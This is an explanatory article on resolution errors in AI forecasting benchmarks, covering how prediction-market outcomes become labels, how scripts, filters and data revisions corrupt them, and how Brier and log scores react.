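# Resolution errors in benchmarks that score AI forecasting systems

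## Where a forecasting benchmark gets its answers

A forecasting benchmark tests how well AI systems predict events. Its operators ask a system questions about the future, collect a probability for each, and compare the probabilities with recorded outcomes. They seldom investigate events themselves. They take the outcomes from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade on what will happen, from forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and from public statistics. Some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Such a mistake is called a resolution error, and a system that forecast well loses marks because of it.

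Scores are now close enough for resolution errors to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. On a separate benchmark run by Metaculus, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that this gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

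### From a question to an outcome

Question 1558 on Metaculus, open since November 2018, is whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of the world's banana exports before 2035. The Cavendish took over the export trade after a fungus destroyed the previous favourite, the Gros Michel, and a related fungus is now attacking Cavendish plantations. The question is a convenient example because *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces its whole record.

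The resolution criteria, not the headline, determine the answer to a forecasting question. They are the written rules for turning events into an answer. For this question, the answer is YES if the Cavendish falls below 50% of worldwide annual banana exports in any year from 2018 to 2034, even if it recovers afterwards. The criteria don't specify a source for the export figures or whether the 50% is measured by weight or by value.

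A resolver applies the rules, and may be a person, a panel or an AI system. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this, and they can resolve a yes/no question as YES, NO, "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". They choose "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is unclear, for instance if nobody publishes banana exports by variety. They choose "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question fails to cover them. For example, if growers switched to a gene-edited Cavendish that resists the fungus, everyone would know which banana was being exported, but the criteria would not settle whether it counts. Metaculus scores neither resolution, so for a benchmark both amount to an annulment, a decision that the question has no valid outcome. Administrators can also reverse a mistaken resolution.

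"Resolution" means both the resolver's decision and the outcome the resolver records. A benchmark then stores its own copy of that outcome, usually as 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and this copy is the label. Under ForecastBench's rule, the banana question resolves to whatever outcome appears on its Metaculus page. If Metaculus gets the answer wrong, ForecastBench's label will be wrong about exports, even though it follows the rule.

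*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a forecast as the probability that Z = 1, given the information available before the resolution date, where Z = 1 means that the question resolves affirmatively. Under this definition, the forecaster is predicting the resolver's ruling. Almost everyone reads the resulting score as accuracy about the world, but the two are the same only when the resolvers are right.

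### The two scores

Suppose a system gives the banana question a 10% chance of YES. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o:

Brier = (f − o)²

A system that forecasts a 10% chance of YES scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the answer is NO and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is YES. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% on every question gets 0.25 each time.

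The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Our system's 10% forecast scores ln(0.9) ≈ −0.11 if the answer is NO and ln(0.1) ≈ −2.30 if it is YES, and scores nearer zero are better. The log score and the Brier score differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If the forecast had been 1% and the answer YES, the Brier score would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, a modest change near its maximum of 1, while the log score would have doubled to −4.61. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores negative infinity.

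Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting an honest probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of YES is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast, so it remains even when f equals p and the second term is zero. At p = 0.1 the first term is 0.09, so even a forecaster who always gives the correct probability averages 0.09 on such questions and scores 0.81 on one in ten of them.

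Since March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard has shown the Brier Index, a rescaled version of the Brier score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier) × 100%, so an average Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, and always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%. An index of 70% does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of questions right. ForecastBench adjusts the Brier scores for each question's difficulty before converting them, and for market questions this adjustment can depend on the market's own price.

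### Live benchmarks and backtests

A forecasting benchmark can be run live or as a backtest. In a live benchmark, the operators collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers, then wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, they use questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the system to information from before the outcome.

Backtests give results at once because their questions have already resolved, but the answers can leak to the model. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or the material the model receives during the test may contain information from after the forecast date. The second happens easily when a system can search the web. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons, discusses a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which leakage was plausible because a search engine had indexed articles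 under the wrong dates. Karger and colleagues add that a fixed set of past questions becomes less useful as newer models are trained on data from the period it covers, and that developers' published knowledge cut-offs are not always accurate.

Live testing prevents most of this. Prominent comparisons of models with people now usually use it, including the Metaculus bot tournaments. These have 300 to 500 questions a season, most of them imported from the site's ordinary feed.

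The trade-off between backtests and live benchmarks is different for resolution errors. The builders of a backtest have all the labels before they publish and can take their time checking them, but any mistake they miss stays in the dataset and counts against every system tested on it. The operators of a live benchmark cannot check the labels in advance, because these arrive over months or years, often automatically, and the leaderboard changes as they do. However, a live system that keeps rechecking its sources can pick up a correction.

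### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main example from here on because it is large, public and unusually well documented. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a live benchmark that draws questions from nine sources. Four are platforms where people forecast or trade. Questions from these are called market questions, although one of the platforms, Metaculus, is not strictly a market. The other five are datasets, and software creates "dataset questions" from them by filling in templates. One dataset question from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record a month later, according to Wikipedia.

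| Source | What it supplies | Questions in the bank, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market questions | 915 |
| Metaculus | Market questions | 722 |
| Manifold | Market questions | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market questions | 18 |
| ACLED | Counts of protests, riots and armed conflict | 3,220 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Market prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Sports records, chess ratings and similar facts | 428 |
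| FRED | Economic series | 166 |
| DBnomics | Public statistics, including weather readings | 52 |

The counts come from a paper by Karger and colleagues, which describes a format that the institute has since replaced. Each round then had 1,000 questions for AI systems, and half of them were combinations, which asked for probabilities for two events jointly. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the newer format, with 250 market and 250 dataset questions in each fortnightly round. Rounds were still that size in August 2026, when Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 33 rounds of published forecasts. Systems give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date. In the original design, those dates ran from a week to ten years ahead. All of these questions are yes/no.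 In July 2026 the institute announced revised dataset questions for the autumn, along with quantile questions, which ask for points on a range of possible values.

Every night at midnight UTC, the software collects new questions and outcomes and recalculates the scores. For a dataset question, it looks up the latest figure in the series, so a later revision of the data can change the answer. For a market question, it waits for the platform's decision. The banana question may not get one until 2035. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, the software meanwhile uses the previous day's crowd forecast as a provisional label. If the crowd forecast is 8%, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004. Because the export outcome is still unknown, this score measures only agreement with the crowd.

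The overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score, so each group of questions counts for half, whatever its size. Dominus points out that in August 2026 the superforecasters' result rested on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. One market label therefore weighed about nine times as much as one dataset label. Market labels are also the ones that people decide, often by interpreting prose. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the leaderboard for its own charts, so a bad label can affect those too.

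### The kinds of error

An answer can go wrong in the records of what happened, on the platform, or inside the benchmark. All of the errors described below could affect the banana question.

| Error | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A stored YES or NO contradicts the question's own rules | The Cavendish share dips to 45% in 2031 and recovers; the resolver looks only at 2034 and records NO |
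| Missed annulment | A question gets a YES or NO when it should have had no outcome | Nobody publishes exports by variety, and the resolver records NO anyway |
| Needless annulment | The platform voids a question that had a valid outcome | An administrator finds no figures and annuls, although a UN agency had published them |
| Source-dependent outcome | The answer changes with the source, data release or platform | One trade database puts the lowest share at 49%, another at 51% |
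| Correct outcome copied wrongly | The platform is right and the benchmark's label is not | Metaculus resolves NO and an import script stores a 1 |

These categories overlap slightly. A copying error also produces a wrong label, but it has its own row because fixing it requires no change by the platform. A source-dependent outcome is not necessarily a mistake, provided the rules specify which source governs. The label error rate is the share of questions whose stored label is wrong or should be an annulment. It excludes needless annulments because those questions drop out of the dataset, which makes the dataset smaller but not less accurate.

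*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,499 questions that AI agents wrote and other agents resolved. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its blacklist, under either of two executive orders, in the last weeks of 2025. The agents did not properly search the government database that held the answer. They found nothing in Google's results, took that as a sign that nothing had happened, and resolved the question incorrectly. A human expert later re-resolved a random 100 of the questions and found that three should have been annulled because the required data were unavailable. The automated resolver had given two of those three a YES or NO.

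The same project shows how a question can be annulled needlessly. One question about road-safety grants depended on what a government web page had listed between two dates. Under one prompt, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 concluded that this could no longer be verified, but in other attempts it found archived copies of the page and resolved the question. Errors can also arise in copying. ForecastBench's printed record of the banana question correctly gives its source as Metaculus, but the introduction for forecasters in the same record says the question is from Manifold. This error does not affect the outcome, but it shows that a question's fields can become inconsistent between the platform and the benchmark.

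### Why nobody notices

Anyone can check the answer key of a mathematics test by reworking the problems, and a programmer can run a disputed piece of code again, but a forecast event happens only once. Bosse and colleagues note that the ideal answer to a forecasting question would be a probability, whereas the actual outcome is a single draw from it. If the correct probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% outscores one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 Brier points per question. Chance outweighs that difference until the two have answered roughly 340 independent questions. A single outcome therefore can't show which forecaster was right, or that a label was false.

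A surprising label is only weak evidence of a resolution error. Suppose excellent forecasters give each of 1,000 events a 5% chance, and a resolver flips 2% of labels at random. About 50 of the events happen, and 49 of those are correctly labeled YES. Of the 950 that do not happen, 19 are labeled YES by mistake. That makes 68 surprising labels, of which 49 are correct. Removing all 68 would delete mostly correct answers and make overconfident forecasters look better than they are.

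The remaining error in that example is an event that happened but was recorded as NO, so it looks the same as the 931 correct NOs. Such errors are also easy to miss in real question sets, where many answers are NO. About 71% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved came out NO, and when the event is an obscure administrative one, such as the addition of a few names to a sanctions list, anyone checking the answers is unlikely to remember reading something that contradicts a wrong NO.

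The remaining option is to redo the resolver's work. This took the expert in their study an average of 13 minutes per question with AI help. At that pace, the 250 market questions in a single ForecastBench round would take about 54 hours, and a new round begins every two weeks.

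## How platform records become labelled questions

Few benchmark builders resolve the questions again themselves. A backtest can start from more than 10,000 platform records, so its builders write a script that downloads each record, reads the outcome, converts it to YES or NO, filters the questions and stores the rest. Copying errors can arise at several of these steps. Filters can remove wrong labels, but several in current use also remove correct ones, and not at random.

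### Downloading the records

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) published their full download procedure in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*. They wanted to know whether models that remember past events accurately also forecast better, so they needed resolved questions in nine subject areas, from climate to elections. Their script requested markets in batches of 100 from Polymarket's API, which lets programs fetch the site's data. In each area it accepted the first 150 markets that passed a series of checks. Climate yielded only 100, so the set had 1,300 resolved questions.

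The first 150 are not a random sample, because they came in the order Polymarket's software listed them, which might follow age, size or something else. Checking every label in this set would therefore give the label error rate for these 1,300 questions, not for Polymarket as a whole. Applying one dataset's error rate to another is risky even when both come from the same platform.

A download can also include groups of related markets. Polymarket often runs an election as separate yes/no markets, one for each candidate. If the resolver names the wrong winner in a ten-candidate election, two of the ten labels are wrong, because the false winner is marked YES and the true winner is marked NO. A benchmark that keeps all ten markets counts one human mistake twice. Bhaskara and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept groups like this.

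### Reading the outcome from a price

Many builders take the outcome from a field in which the platform states it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead infers it from the final price. In this backtest, AI agents research Polymarket events and forecast them at several past dates. A YES share on Polymarket pays $1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO, so the price of a settled market shows which side won. *Forecast-Dojo* labels a yes/no market YES if its final YES price is 0.99 or above, and NO if it is 0.01 or below.

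A market whose final price falls between the two thresholds gets no label, which excludes some irregular outcomes. For instance, the price ends near 0.50 if Polymarket splits the payout equally between the two sides. An event with several options has a YES price for each, and the rule requires exactly one winner. Final prices of 0.995, 0.004 and 0.002 therefore give a valid label. The event gets no label if two prices end above 0.99, which would mean that two supposedly exclusive options had both won, or if every price ends near zero.

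The thresholds can't detect a wrong ruling. If the resolver picks the wrong candidate, that candidate's shares pay $1, and the final price is as close to 1 as it would be after a correct ruling, because by then it reflects the payout rather than the traders' judgement.

If a script reads the price before the platform has settled the market, the label records only what traders expect. Even if traders are right 99% of the time when they pay 0.99, one such label in a hundred will be wrong. That would be about two of the 230 events on which Forecast-Dojo tests models. Ye and colleagues avoid most of this risk by starting from events that had already resolved. A builder who lowered the threshold to 0.95 to keep more questions could have up to five wrong labels in a hundred.

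### Converting the outcome to YES or NO

Some platform questions have two possible answers other than YES and NO. Bhaskara and colleagues required the outcome field to contain YES or NO, but the sample titles they print include "Will BTC or ETH reach all-time high first?" and "House control after 2024 election?", whose natural answers are names. For three of the four models they compared, exactly 1,264 of the 1,300 questions had both a numerical forecast and a yes/no outcome. They don't explain the missing 36, but three models are unlikely to fail equally often by chance, so those questions probably had no usable outcome.

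If so, leaving them out didn't harm the labels. A script that instead treats the first answer on the platform's list as YES is dangerous, because the forecaster may read the question the other way round, which would invert the label. A forecast of 90% for the side that won would then score 0.81 instead of 0.01.

Conversion can also break when a platform changes its data format. *Updates to Metaculus API*, which christian posted before Metaculus relaunched its site in 2024, told people who run forecasting bots which fields would change. The old format stored the outcome as a decimal number in a field called "resolution". In the new format, a script has to check a true/false field called "resolved" and then look for "resolution" inside a nested block called "question". Another field, "resolved_option", was removed. If a script finds an empty field after such a change and keeps running instead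 of stopping with an error, it can fill a dataset with wrong labels.

Annulled questions are the most at risk of being mislabelled. The notice has no codes for "Ambiguous" or "Annulled" in either format, so a builder who relied on it would have to guess. In the old format, 1 and 0 are natural codes for YES and NO, but no decimal number is a natural code for an annulment, so the platform would need to leave the field empty or use a special value. If it used −1, and a builder's script labelled everything above 0.5 as YES and everything else as NO, every annulled question would be labelled NO. These would be missed annulments, even though Metaculus had annulled the questions correctly.

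The new format could cause different mistakes. The "resolved" field might well be true for an annulled question, which has no valid outcome, because the administrator has finished with it. And if the nested field holds words, a careless script can turn "no" into YES, because the programming language Python treats any non-empty text as true. Builders can check for these problems by downloading one question of each kind (YES, NO, Ambiguous and Annulled) and comparing the stored values with the website, and can repeat the check whenever the format changes. The notice recommended testing the new format before the relaunch, which Metaculus made possible by supporting both formats for a while.

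### Closing times that come too late

The Metaculus change also replaced "close_time" and "resolve_time" with "scheduled_close_time" and "scheduled_resolve_time". The new names suggest that these fields hold planned times, and a question can resolve long before its planned date. Kalshi's records have a similar problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kalshi's listed closing time is a trading deadline, which may fall hours or days after the public learns the outcome.

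Setting the forecast date from a market's listed closing time can ruin the question when the event happens early, even though the label is still correct. Suppose a market asks whether a legislature will pass a bill by 30 June and is listed as closing that day, but the bill passes on 20 June. A builder who asks for forecasts two days before the close is asking eight days after the result was in the news. A model with a search tool can look up the answer and get a nearly perfect score, while a model without one has to guess, and the difference looks like forecasting skill. The market's own price will also be close to 1 by then, which makes the market look like an excellent forecaster.

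Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they let Google's Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days. They excluded any market whose listed closing time was more than an hour after the true resolution time, using the expected expiration time in Kalshi's data to spot the mismatch in advance. They also stopped trading three hours before each event resolved.

Several backtests set the last permitted date by counting back from the recorded close. Forecast-Dojo, for example, leaves a two-day buffer, which protects against a mismatch of a few hours but not of a week. Ye and colleagues also have an AI judge read the news articles available at the last permitted date and reject the event if they give away the outcome.

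### What the filters remove

Three more datasets help show what filters do. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) collected questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold to see which subjects models forecast well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used Polymarket questions to compare ways of organising teams of AI agents. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Forecast-Dojo) tested whether models forecast better when they can read old Reddit posts.

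| Dataset | Starting pool | Kept | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo, evaluation events | 13,920 | 230 | Open for at least 8 days, steady trading, informative prices, enough news |
| Forecast-Dojo, training events | 13,671 | 1,338 | The same |
| HINDCAST | 7,913, of which 3,427 had a YES or NO | 216 | Strong Reddit evidence, equal numbers of YES and NO |
| Karkar and Chopra | About 10,000 | 392 | Trading volume, two rounds of AI judging |
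| Bhaskara and colleagues | – | 1,300 | YES or NO outcome, date range, no duplicates, first 150 per subject |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | – | 100 | Volume of at least $50,000, valid outcome, balance across subjects and prices |

Forecast-Dojo keeps fewer than 2% of its evaluation pool, and HINDCAST keeps about 6% of its resolved markets. Filters that remove this much largely determine what kind of question a benchmark contains, and the benchmark's label error rate can differ greatly from the platform's.

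**Trading volume.** Filtering by trading activity often removes more markets than any other filter. Ye and colleagues count a day as reliable for a yes/no market if it has at least six trades and 200 shares. They keep a market only if at least 80% of its days are reliable and it has no more than three unreliable days in a row. These limits, along with slightly looser ones for events with several options, cut the evaluation pool from 7,590 events to 423. Bhaskara and colleagues set no minimum volume for their main download.

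The usual reason for such a filter is that prices in a busy market are more informative. It may also remove some wrong labels, since a market with few traders has few people to object to a bad ruling. But a liquid market can still be settled wrongly, because most trading happens before the ruling and the resolver doesn't have to follow the price. A dispute over the rules can even increase volume, as people trade on how the resolver will interpret them.

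Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat the recorded outcome as ground truth because it comes from an external oracle, the mechanism that reports results to the trading system, rather than from a judge or evaluator. This keeps the experimenters' own AI models out of the scoring, but the oracle can still be wrong, and their $50,000 threshold would not reveal a mistake.

On Manifold, people trade with play money called mana. Anyone can create a market, and the creator usually decides its outcome. Karkar and Chopra's download included "Daily coinflip" and "Will I get a Donation/Payment of 10,000 or more Mana before 2025?" The creator of the donation market may be the only person who paid close attention to the answer, and may have bet on it. Another market was about whether its own probability would close above 50%, so traders could change the outcome by trading.

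An honest creator will record the coin flip correctly, so labels for such questions can be right. But an outsider often has no way to check them, and the questions are a poor test of whether a model understands the world. A volume filter removes many of these questions because few people trade on a stranger's finances, but those about popular users can attract enough traders to pass.

Karkar and Chopra therefore followed their volume filter with a quality check by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model sorted questions into six subjects, such as politics and sports, and marked the rest as irrelevant. About 700 questions remained, including one about whether a particular Manifold user would be active on the site again before April. A second round with a stricter prompt reduced the set to 392.

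A judge of this kind can recognise a personal, trivial or badly worded question by reading it. Detecting a wrong label requires resolving the question again, because a clear question about a famous event reads the same whether or not the resolver answered it correctly.

Nearly all builders drop questions that have no YES or NO outcome. Bhaskara and colleagues discard null, ambiguous and non-binary outcomes, while Nechepurenko and Shuvalov exclude invalid and split markets. This filtering removes questions that the platform has annulled, but it also changes the mix of questions. It doesn't catch questions that the platform should have annulled but didn't, because their records look valid.

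For their trading test, Gu and colleagues excluded Kalshi's "mentions" markets, which ask whether someone will say a particular word or phrase in public. They did so because models had forecast these markets poorly in earlier data, not because of disputed outcomes, although the answer can depend on an exact wording or an unclear recording. The exclusion is sensible for a trader, who can choose what to bet on, but in a benchmark it would improve the models' scores without correcting any labels. If a model averages 0.25 on a category that makes up a tenth of the test and 0.15 on the rest, dropping the category improves its overall score from 0.16 to 0.15.

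They removed one other market, on the top-ranked AI model at the end of April 2026, because its rules did not name a ranking. A human reader caught this problem, which a filter on volume or on the outcome field would have missed.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov exclude yes/no markets that belong to a larger event, such as one market per election candidate, to avoid including many questions with extreme prices. This also prevents a mistake about one election from producing several wrong labels. To find these groups, they use the platform's event identifier where there is one and otherwise look for questions that begin with similar words, so they may miss some groups.

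### Filters that depend on the outcome

The filters described so far could remove a question without regard to which side won, except those that require an outcome to exist. That requirement can distort a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest with a definite answer, the answer must be NO.

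By contrast, the banana question from the previous section can resolve YES early but can't resolve NO until the period ends. Suppose a builder in 2028 downloads 100 questions of this type, of which ten have resolved YES and 90 are still open. Keeping only the resolved questions produces a test with ten correctly labelled YES answers and no NOs. A forecaster who correctly gave each question a 10% chance of an early YES scores 0.81 on each of the ten, while a reckless forecaster who said 99% scores 0.0001.

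Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had already resolved. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. Forecast-Dojo requires each event to open and close within a fixed period. This meets the recommendation if the recorded close is the original deadline, but if it is the day the market actually ended, events with later deadlines can still be included by resolving early.

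HINDCAST has a more unusual filter. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit users had discussed beforehand, since they couldn't test whether reading an archive helps if it never mentions the event. For each market, an AI judge ran five searches for each side and graded the posts it found. Strong evidence for a side added two points, weak evidence added one, and contrary evidence subtracted one. A final step combined the results for the two sides into a score, positive when the posts supported the side that won, and a verdict of strong, weak or none. The researchers kept only markets with a strong verdict.

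The verdict is supposed to describe the overall quality of the evidence, so a market with strong evidence for the losing side may sometimes have passed. But Ye and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how well the earlier discussion supports the resolved side. To the extent that the test measures this, it removes markets that were resolved wrongly along with markets where the Reddit discussion favoured the wrong side.

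A simplified example shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 markets in which Reddit clearly favours one side, and suppose that the favoured side really wins 800 of them. The resolver flips 2% of labels at random, which makes 20 wrong labels. The recorded winner then matches Reddit's favourite in 788 markets:

800 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.02 = 784 + 4 = 788

The other 212 consist of 196 real surprises and 16 wrong labels. A filter that keeps only the 788 matches removes 16 of the 20 wrong labels and lowers the label error rate from 2% to 0.5%. But it also discards about 12 real surprises for each wrong label it removes.

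Suppose one forecaster always gives the favoured side 80%, which is the correct probability, and another always gives it 99%. With perfect labels and no filter, they would score 0.160 and 0.196.

| Questions in the test | Number kept | Wrong labels | Brier score at 80% | Brier score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| Only those that match Reddit's favourite | 788 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.0001 |
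| All matches and a quarter of the rest | 841 | 8 | 0.078 | 0.062 |

The wrong labels raise the better forecaster's score by 0.007 and do not change the ranking. The strict filter lowers that score by 0.127 and puts the overconfident forecaster first. A less strict filter also reverses the ranking if it discards more than about 56% of the markets in which the record contradicts Reddit.

The real filter was less strict than the one in the second row. Nearly all of HINDCAST's entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and most resolved NO despite enthusiastic posts from fans. Models with access to Reddit did worse on these questions, so some misleading discussion clearly survived the filter. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, by as much as 23%, on markets chosen partly because the archive contained good evidence. The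 gain would still probably be smaller on markets chosen without reference to the winning outcome.

### Balancing the answers

HINDCAST's second filter also uses the outcome. In the original pool, 2,851 markets had resolved NO and 576 YES, so a model could have done well by always answering NO. Ye and colleagues selected 106 YES and 110 NO questions to prevent this. Overall, about 18% of the YES markets and 4% of the NO markets remained.

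The change in proportions makes well-calibrated probabilities look wrong. Suppose 1,000 markets each have a 20% chance of YES and survive at those rates regardless of subject. About 37 of the 200 YES markets and 31 of the 800 NO markets remain. A forecaster who gave each market a 20% chance would look wrong, because 54% of the remaining questions resolved YES. Market prices are distorted in the same way, which makes them an easier baseline for the models to beat than they were on the original pool.

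Balancing can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that a resolver flips 2% of labels at random in a pool of 1,000 questions, and that 830 of the recorded answers are NO and 170 are YES. Most events in the pool did not happen, so most of the mistakes are false YESes. About 17 of the 170 recorded YESes are wrong, or 10%, but only about three of the 830 recorded NOs are. A sample with equal numbers of each answer then has a label error rate of about 5%, even though the builder added no mistakes. HINDCAST's Reddit filter may have removed some false YESes before balancing, so the benchmark's error rate could be lower.

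For events with several options, Forecast-Dojo's activity filter depends on the outcome because it counts trades on the option that won. If an outsider wins after weeks in which almost nobody traded on it, the event is likely to fail the filter even if the favourites traded heavily, so the filter tends to remove surprising results.

Another of its tests has the opposite effect. To remove questions that were too easy, Ye and colleagues take the market's daily probability m for the recorded outcome and require the average of −ln(m) to be at least 0.05. A market that stays at 97% YES and resolves YES has an average of 0.03, so they drop it. If the same market resolves NO, the average is 3.5 and it passes. If this test alone were applied to 1,000 markets at 97%, with correct prices and 1% of labels flipped at random, it would keep only the 39 or so with a recorded NO. About ten of those would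 be wrong, so the label error rate would rise from 1% to about 25%.

A companion test can remove some wrongly resolved markets. It keeps a market only if the price moved mainly towards the recorded outcome or moved a lot in total. A market that stayed at 97% before a mistaken NO may fail both conditions, but it may pass if the data include the price collapse after the ruling. Together, the two tests removed only 45 of the 423 evaluation events that reached them, so they affect the final set far less than the activity filter does.

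Builders can avoid most of these problems by hiding the outcome from whatever filters the questions. Forecast-Dojo does this in its last stage, where an AI judge decides whether the news archive contains enough evidence for an informed forecast. The judge sees neither the outcome nor any prices, so a question can pass even if there is strong evidence for the outcome that didn't happen. This stage serves the same purpose as HINDCAST's Reddit filter. It won't remove wrong labels, but it shouldn't favour forecasters who trusted the evidence too much.

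A benchmark can also select questions by an earlier market price, without knowing the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov spread their 100 questions across the range of market prices a day or more before resolution, and 53% resolved YES, though they had not aimed for a balance. A market still near 50% that late may be a close sports match, or the event may be over and traders may disagree about the rules. Including more mid-priced markets could therefore bring in more disputed outcomes.

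### Storing the question and its label

A builder can still lose information at the last step, when giving the question to a model. Karkar and Chopra gave their models each question's text and creation date. The correct answer to one question, "Will MATS applications open in March?", was YES. Without news articles, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and answered correctly. When the researchers added articles, many of them about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model took MATS to mean the show and answered NO. The label was right for the platform's question, but the short text was ambiguous. Storing the full resolution criteria and showing them to the model makes such mismatches less likely.

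The stored record also determines whether anyone can repair a label later. If it contains only a 1 or a 0, a reader can't tell whether an error came from the platform or the script. The platform's identifier, the outcome in its original form and the download date would usually settle that. Bhaskara and colleagues keep the identifier, the outcome and the settlement time, among other fields.

Builders also have to choose between a fixed dataset and one that can change. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published tagged versions of their files so others can reproduce their scores exactly, including the effect of any wrong label. Ye and colleagues released HINDCAST as a list of market identifiers with code to rebuild the dataset. If Polymarket's record has since changed, a rebuilt copy can pick up the new outcome, so two researchers who think they are using the same benchmark may be scoring against different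 labels.

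## Outcomes that depend on the source consulted

A question's label can depend on which source the resolver consulted, even when the resolver followed the question's rules exactly. This happens when statisticians revise their data, when two platforms settle the same event under different rules, or when the rules leave the choice of source to the resolver.

### Figures that change after publication

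ForecastBench's answers to dataset questions change as publishers update and revise the data, as Karger and colleagues explained in a 2025 conference talk. A label can therefore change after ForecastBench has scored forecasts against it.

Two of the main suppliers routinely revise their figures. ACLED (2023), the source of half the question bank in 2024, calls its conflict data a "living dataset" and sets no limit on how far back it will add or change events. An April 2024 entry in ACLED's *Update Log* gives a new estimate of the deaths in a 2021 attack on the Mozambican town of Palma. FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes economic series from other agencies, along with their revisions.

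The US payroll count is one such series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a first estimate soon after each month ends, revises it in the next two monthly reports as late answers from employers arrive, and adjusts it again once a year. These were its first three estimates for June 2025:

| Published | Change in payroll jobs since May | Did payrolls increase? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | +147,000 | YES |
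| August 2025 | +14,000 | YES |
| September 2025 | −13,000 | NO |

A benchmark that asked whether payrolls would be higher in June than in May would have recorded a 1 (yes) if it looked up the answer in July. If it followed ForecastBench's policy, it would have changed the label to 0 (no) in September.

Small revisions matter most when a question has a sharp threshold. One of ForecastBench's templates asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure. Suppose ACLED counts 40 protests in the first month and 44 in the later one, a rise of exactly 10%, so the label is YES. If ACLED then adds one protest to the first month's count, the rise is from 41 to 44, or 7.3%, and the label becomes NO.

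New sources can have the same effect. Before ACLED starts following a new source, it usually goes through several years of that source's reports and adds the events it had missed. This prevents an artificial jump in the counts when the source joins. But if the source adds ten protests to each of the two months in the example, the counts become 50 and 54, a rise of 8%, and the label changes to NO.

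Comparing figures from different versions of the data would be worse. A builder might store the first month's count when writing the question and look up only the later month's count at the end. In this example, the builder would compare the old 40 with the new 54 and find an apparent rise of 35%, most of which comes from the new source. Both figures should come from the same version.

A single revision can also affect several labels, because ForecastBench compares the value on each of a dataset question's resolution dates with the same baseline. One question from July 2024 was about the daily average temperature at Abbeville in northern France. Its baseline was the temperature on 21 July 2024, and the last of its eight resolution dates is in July 2034. If the French weather service corrected the baseline by a few tenths of a degree, the answer could reverse for every date with a temperature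 close to it.

### First release or latest release

The main argument for using the latest release is that it usually rests on more evidence. The September payroll figure included employers who had not replied by July, and ACLED's later counts include events its researchers had not heard about at first. A benchmark meant to measure knowledge of the world should use the better measurement. Using the latest release also means that corrections reach the labels automatically.

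The drawback of updating labels is that none is ever final. A model's rank can change even when neither it nor its competitors have made a new forecast, and older scores become hard to reproduce. ForecastBench reduces the second problem by publishing past versions of its resolution files and leaderboards, so a reader who knows the date of a score can recover the labels used to compute it. Updating labels can also change what a question measures. A forecaster who correctly predicted the count that ACLED's sources gave at the time may score worse because ACLED later added a newspaper as a source.

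If a question resolves on the first release of a statistic, it is clear which number counts, and the label is final as soon as that number is published. The first release is also often the number people want to forecast, since financial markets react to the first payroll figure within seconds. However, it contains more measurement error than later revisions, and a forecaster can gain by predicting the published figure, including its error, rather than the true value.

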